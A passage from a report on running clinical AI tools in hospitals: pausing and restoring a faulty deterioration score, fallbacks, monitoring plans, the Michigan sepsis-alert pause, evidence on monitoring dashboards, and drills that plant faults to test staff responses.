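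Retraining is a poor emergency measure because a model retrained on that night's data would learn from false normal results. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as an option only after staff have found the cause. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, says a changed model should repeat every test it took before launch. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* describes a fixed sequence for that Canadian platform, in which a model that breaches its limits has to pass a new test in silent mode, and the hospital goes back to an earlier version if the problem remains.

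### When pausing does more harm than the fault

Pausing a score may be less cautious than it looks, because nurses who have relied on it for two years may check patients less often without it, and some may never have worked without it. To compare the options using invented figures, suppose two patients deteriorate on an average night, or 20 in ten nights.

| Situation | Noticed promptly | Noticed late in ten nights |
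| --- | --- | --- |
| Score works | 80% | 4 |
| Score has a slight fault | 75% | 5 |
| Score paused, with a good fallback | 75% | 5 |
| Score paused, with no fallback | 60% | 8 |
| Score falsely reassures staff | 50% | 10 |

The hospital should pause the score for the laboratory fault even if it has no fallback, but pausing it for the slight fault without a fallback would leave three more patients waiting for help. A hospital rarely knows these percentages, but before switching anything off it can at least ask what staff will do instead.

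A fallback must not depend on whatever has failed. Here, nurses could calculate an early warning score by hand from the vital signs they already measure. At two minutes a patient, one round of 300 patients would take ten hours of nursing time, or 50 minutes on each of 12 wards. The nurses need to have practised scoring by hand, and the senior doctor on duty needs to expect more calls.

*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes automatic fallbacks in two trials of health apps. One app, Oralytics, prompted 79 people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Each morning its algorithm planned prompts for the next 70 days and stored the plan on people's phones. The algorithm crashed twice, and each time the phones followed the latest stored plan until the team restarted the algorithm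 the next day. The other app, MiWaves, aimed to reduce cannabis use. If its algorithm failed, the software sent each prompt with a probability of 50%.

Random deterioration alerts are harmful, unlike random reminders to brush. Stored scores also go out of date at different speeds. A day-old palliative care score could still be useful to Mayo's clinicians, whereas a six-hour-old deterioration score could be dangerously wrong. Hospitals can copy the practice of choosing a fallback beforehand, but each tool needs its own. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* that without a predefined fallback, people tend to improvise and leave no record of what they did.

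### Telling the wards and finding the affected patients

The message to clinicians should appear where the score was:

> The deterioration score is unavailable because it has had no laboratory results since 02:10. Don't rely on scores shown between 02:10 and 02:55, which may be too low. Use the bedside early warning chart now, and call the senior doctor at the usual totals. The next update is at 04:00.

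The analyst's screen should show which wards have confirmed the message, so the night manager can phone the others. The promised update matters even if there is no news, because without it nurses can't tell whether anyone is still working on the fault.

Someone also has to find the patients whom the fault may already have harmed. In the 45 minutes before the analyst hid the score, the laboratory would have issued about 18 results that were never included in it. The laboratory can list those patients, and the senior doctor can look through their results in perhaps half an hour. The dashboard should show the list with each patient's last reliable score, so she can start with those already close to the alert threshold. When the feed returns, the software can recalculate the missed scores and add to the list anyone who should have had an alert.

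### Restoring the score and keeping the record

The connection comes back at 5:30, but the analyst keeps the scores hidden for another hour. She checks that the delayed results have reached the right patients and compares the scores with those from the same hour on earlier Saturdays. At 6:30 she restores the display and tells the wards to stop using the paper chart. The pause has lasted three hours and 35 minutes. If nobody had been able to act before Monday morning, unreliable scores would have stayed on screen for almost 54 hours.

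An hour is enough to check a repaired connection, but a changed model needs a longer silent trial. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* explains that the length of this trial depends on how common the predicted event is and how far ahead the model predicts.

The record should keep the exact data used to calculate the score. By Saturday afternoon, the delayed results will be in patients' charts, and a reviewer could see an alarming 2:20 blood test beside a low 2:30 score and blame the nurse or the model. Ghosh and colleagues report a similar problem in HeartSteps, an app that encourages exercise. When recent step counts arrived late, the algorithm used estimates, and the real counts later overwrote them, so researchers could no longer reconstruct some of its decisions.

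In the two app trials, the teams recorded when each fault occurred, how many people it affected, which fallback took over and how they fixed it. *AI Application Operations* (2026) recommends linking each response to the signal that prompted it. The hospital could then work out which warnings had led to anything useful.

### What a monitoring plan settles beforehand

The analyst could act within 15 minutes because other people had already made the difficult decisions and written them into a monitoring plan. These are example entries for that plan.

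| Part of the plan | Entry for the deterioration score |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | Laboratory results per hour at each time of day; sensitivity in the first three months |
| Thresholds | Warning after 30 minutes without results; scores hidden after 45 |
| Named people | Clinical lead and deputy; the on-call analyst, who may hide scores without approval |
| Escalation route | Analyst, then deputy after 5 minutes, then night manager after 10 |
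| Criteria for withdrawal | Sensitivity below the agreed minimum for two quarters despite repairs, or a pause of more than 90 days |

The withdrawal criteria are the easiest to leave out, because people launching a tool rarely want to discuss when to stop using it. They are also the hardest to agree on later, when the hospital has paid for the tool and some departments like it. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* predicts that some models will have limited lives, because their accuracy declines and can't be restored, a better alternative appears, or changes in clinical practice make them obsolete.

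*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) suggests setting a target for the average time to detect a fault, with rules for what happens if the hospital misses it. It also suggests that staff reset thresholds at regular intervals and after major changes. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), which concerns the exchange of health data rather than clinical AI, recommends one named executive, one operational delegate and an earlier version that staff can return to and have tested within the last six months. That test is worth copying, since a hospital may otherwise discover during a fault that the old version no longer runs. The recommendations are reasonable, but neither paper shows that following them helps hospitals find faults sooner.

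The plan should also set how often people check the dashboard. Four members of the Mayo team took monthly turns to check Control Tower every Monday and Thursday, which took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong. A fault that began on a Thursday evening could go unnoticed until Monday unless an automatic message revealed it. That delay may be acceptable for palliative care referrals, but not for a deterioration score. Repair times also depend on staffing. IT staff usually fixed technical faults the same day, but repairs took up to a week while some of them were on furlough during the pandemic.

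No plan will list every fault. Both app trials checked for an unreasonable number of prompts, and neither detected one. But MiWaves ran out of computer memory twice, which nobody had put on the list of serious faults. The team then added a memory check, which gave a useful warning later in the trial.

Many hospitals have no such plan. Most of the institutions and research groups interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* monitored their models with ad hoc methods. One informatics leader recalled that about five years earlier "we weren’t monitoring anything". Practice may be changing. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other health IT leaders now design a tool's off switch before launch.

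### Hospitals that paused or withdrew a tool

The clearest published case of a pause is from the University of Michigan, which suspended alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. It had admitted its first COVID-19 patient between three and four weeks earlier.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They aligned each hospital's figures to the week of its first COVID-19 case.

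| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week later | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks later | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks later | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

In the first week, the number of alerts fell slightly because hospitals were emptying, so a graph of the total would have looked normal. But the share of patients with an alert was already rising, and by the second week it was well above its earlier level of 9% to 10%. If Michigan followed the average, a dashboard showing this share could have prompted a review at least a week before the pause.

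It is less clear whether pausing was right. The researchers didn't measure the model's accuracy, and the patients who remained in hospital were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The paper also doesn't report how long passed between the nurses' first complaints and the pause, or how long the pause lasted.

Other withdrawals had little to do with malfunctions. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) describes health systems dropping tools that patients ignored or that Epic's own products had made redundant. Nebraska Medicine ended a trial of AI for its cancer registry because accuracy levelled off near 80% (Bruce, *The pilot we killed*, 2026). These cases are too few to show how quickly hospitals usually act. Hospitals could help one another by publishing, for each incident, when the fault began, when someone noticed it, when staff stopped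 relying on the tool and when the tool returned to use.

### What would show that a dashboard works

An easy-to-use dashboard might not help staff find faults or lead them to act on the faults they find. There appears to be no published controlled comparison of AI monitoring dashboards, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of display.

| What a study measures | AI monitoring dashboards | Nearest other evidence |
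| --- | --- | --- |
| Usability: can people operate it? | Interviews and inspection for VAMOS; a small test of mock-ups in Rhode Island | A test of a patient monitor with 22 nurses |
| Detection: do they find faults sooner? | Reports of faults found at Mayo, with no comparison | Experiments on how quickly clinicians find patient data |
| Action: do they respond correctly? | Reports of repairs, with no comparison | Two randomised trials of feedback to clinicians |
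| Patient outcome: does anyone fare better? | None | A before-and-after study of infections |

Oh, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction*, tested a patient monitor that displays an AI risk score. In a simulated intensive care unit, 22 nurses with an average of almost 14 years' experience attempted 18 tasks after 15 minutes of training. The overall success rate was 90%, and satisfaction averaged 4.5 out of 5. But only 45% managed to set the score's alarm limits, because the button was hard to see, and only 55% found the graph of past scores.

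A nurse who can't find that graph would have trouble noticing that a score had been stuck for hours. The study also found that 27% of the nurses failed to identify how severe an alarm was. The nurses' previous system used red, yellow and cyan, while this one used red, flashing yellow and steady yellow. The study measured how well nurses operated a working product, so it can't show whether they would notice a faulty score.

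Experiments with patient displays come closer to measuring detection. *The Impact of Visualization Dashboards on Quality of Care and Clinician Satisfaction* (Khairat, Dukkipati and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 17 papers. In one, 12 nurses answered questions in an average of 26 seconds with an integrated display, compared with 42 seconds with traditional ones, although both were paper prototypes. In a randomised trial of another display, the time clinicians spent gathering data before ward rounds fell from 12 minutes to nine. These studies show that layout can affect speed, but their users knew what to look for, whereas someone watching for an AI fault usually doesn't.

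Studies of feedback dashboards, which show clinicians figures about their own practice, provide evidence about whether clinicians act on what a dashboard shows. *State-of-the-art Dashboards on Clinical Indicator Data to Support Reflection on Practice* (Bucalon, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 18 of these studies. Performance improved in seven of the nine studies that measured it, but most had no randomised control group. In one randomised trial, hospital teams with a dashboard completed 79.3% of a set of discharge measures, compared with 63.2% for teams without it. Visits to the dashboard still fell from 104 in February to 55 in April.

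The other trial found no difference in antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections. Only 28% of clinicians opened the dashboard at least once in nine months. Those who did prescribed antibiotics less often than the control group (42% against 50%), but clinicians who choose to look at their figures may already be more careful. An evaluation of an AI monitoring dashboard should likewise count everyone who was supposed to use it, including those who never logged in.

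Patient outcomes are the most important measure and the hardest to attribute to a dashboard. Khairat and colleagues describe a children's intensive care unit where bloodstream infections from catheters fell from 2.6 to 0.7 per 1,000 catheter days after the unit introduced a dashboard and an electronic checklist together. The comparison was with earlier patients, so the fall cannot be attributed entirely to either tool.

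The effect of AI monitoring on patient outcomes would usually be too small to measure. In the earlier example of an unannounced update, at a hospital with 1,500 sepsis cases a year, finding the cause a fortnight sooner would have prevented about ten missed alerts. Any effect on deaths would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. It is more practical to test whether staff detect problems and act on them.

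### Planting faults in a copy of the system

A hospital can test how staff respond to warnings by planting faults in a copy of its monitoring system. The copy replays several months of past data and has no connection to patients' charts. Researchers might remove a laboratory code, stop one tool from running, lower every score after an update, or make errors more common in one patient group. They should also include an equal number of periods with no fault, some with harmless disturbances such as a holiday weekend. Otherwise, someone who reported a fault every time would always be right.

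Each participant would use the hospital's current display for half the cases and the new one for the other half, in random order. This keeps differences in skill from favouring either display. The display used for each case should also alternate from one participant to the next, in case some faults are easier to find than others. The participants should be the people who would respond to a real warning, including an on-call analyst and a night manager.

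The test has three main outcomes: time to detection, whether the participant chose the correct action, and false alarms. A panel should agree on the correct action for each case beforehand. In some cases, the correct action will be to keep the tool running, so that participants who pause it every time don't get full marks.

Average detection times can mislead because some people never find the fault. Suppose 12 of 24 people find it with the old display, in an average of four minutes, and 20 of 24 find it with the new one, in an average of six. The old display looks faster because its average leaves out the 12 people who never found the fault. The share who find the fault within ten minutes is a fairer measure.

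If staff took the correct action for 50% of faults with one display and 70% with another, researchers would need about 93 attempts with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twenty-four people who each tried four faults on each display would provide 96 attempts per display. Few hospitals have 24 suitable staff, so several hospitals would have to take part, perhaps through a network such as the VAMOS Collaborative.

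People in a test expect faults, so they will probably do better than in routine work. A second stage could use unannounced drills. The hospital would add a dummy tool, which no clinician uses, to the live dashboard and plant a fault in it every month or two. Staff would know that drills happen, but not when or in which tool. One person would hold the schedule and cancel a drill if a real fault occurred, and the system would reveal the drill before anyone phoned a ward. Some drills should take place at night, because daytime drills don't test whether anyone answers the phone at night.
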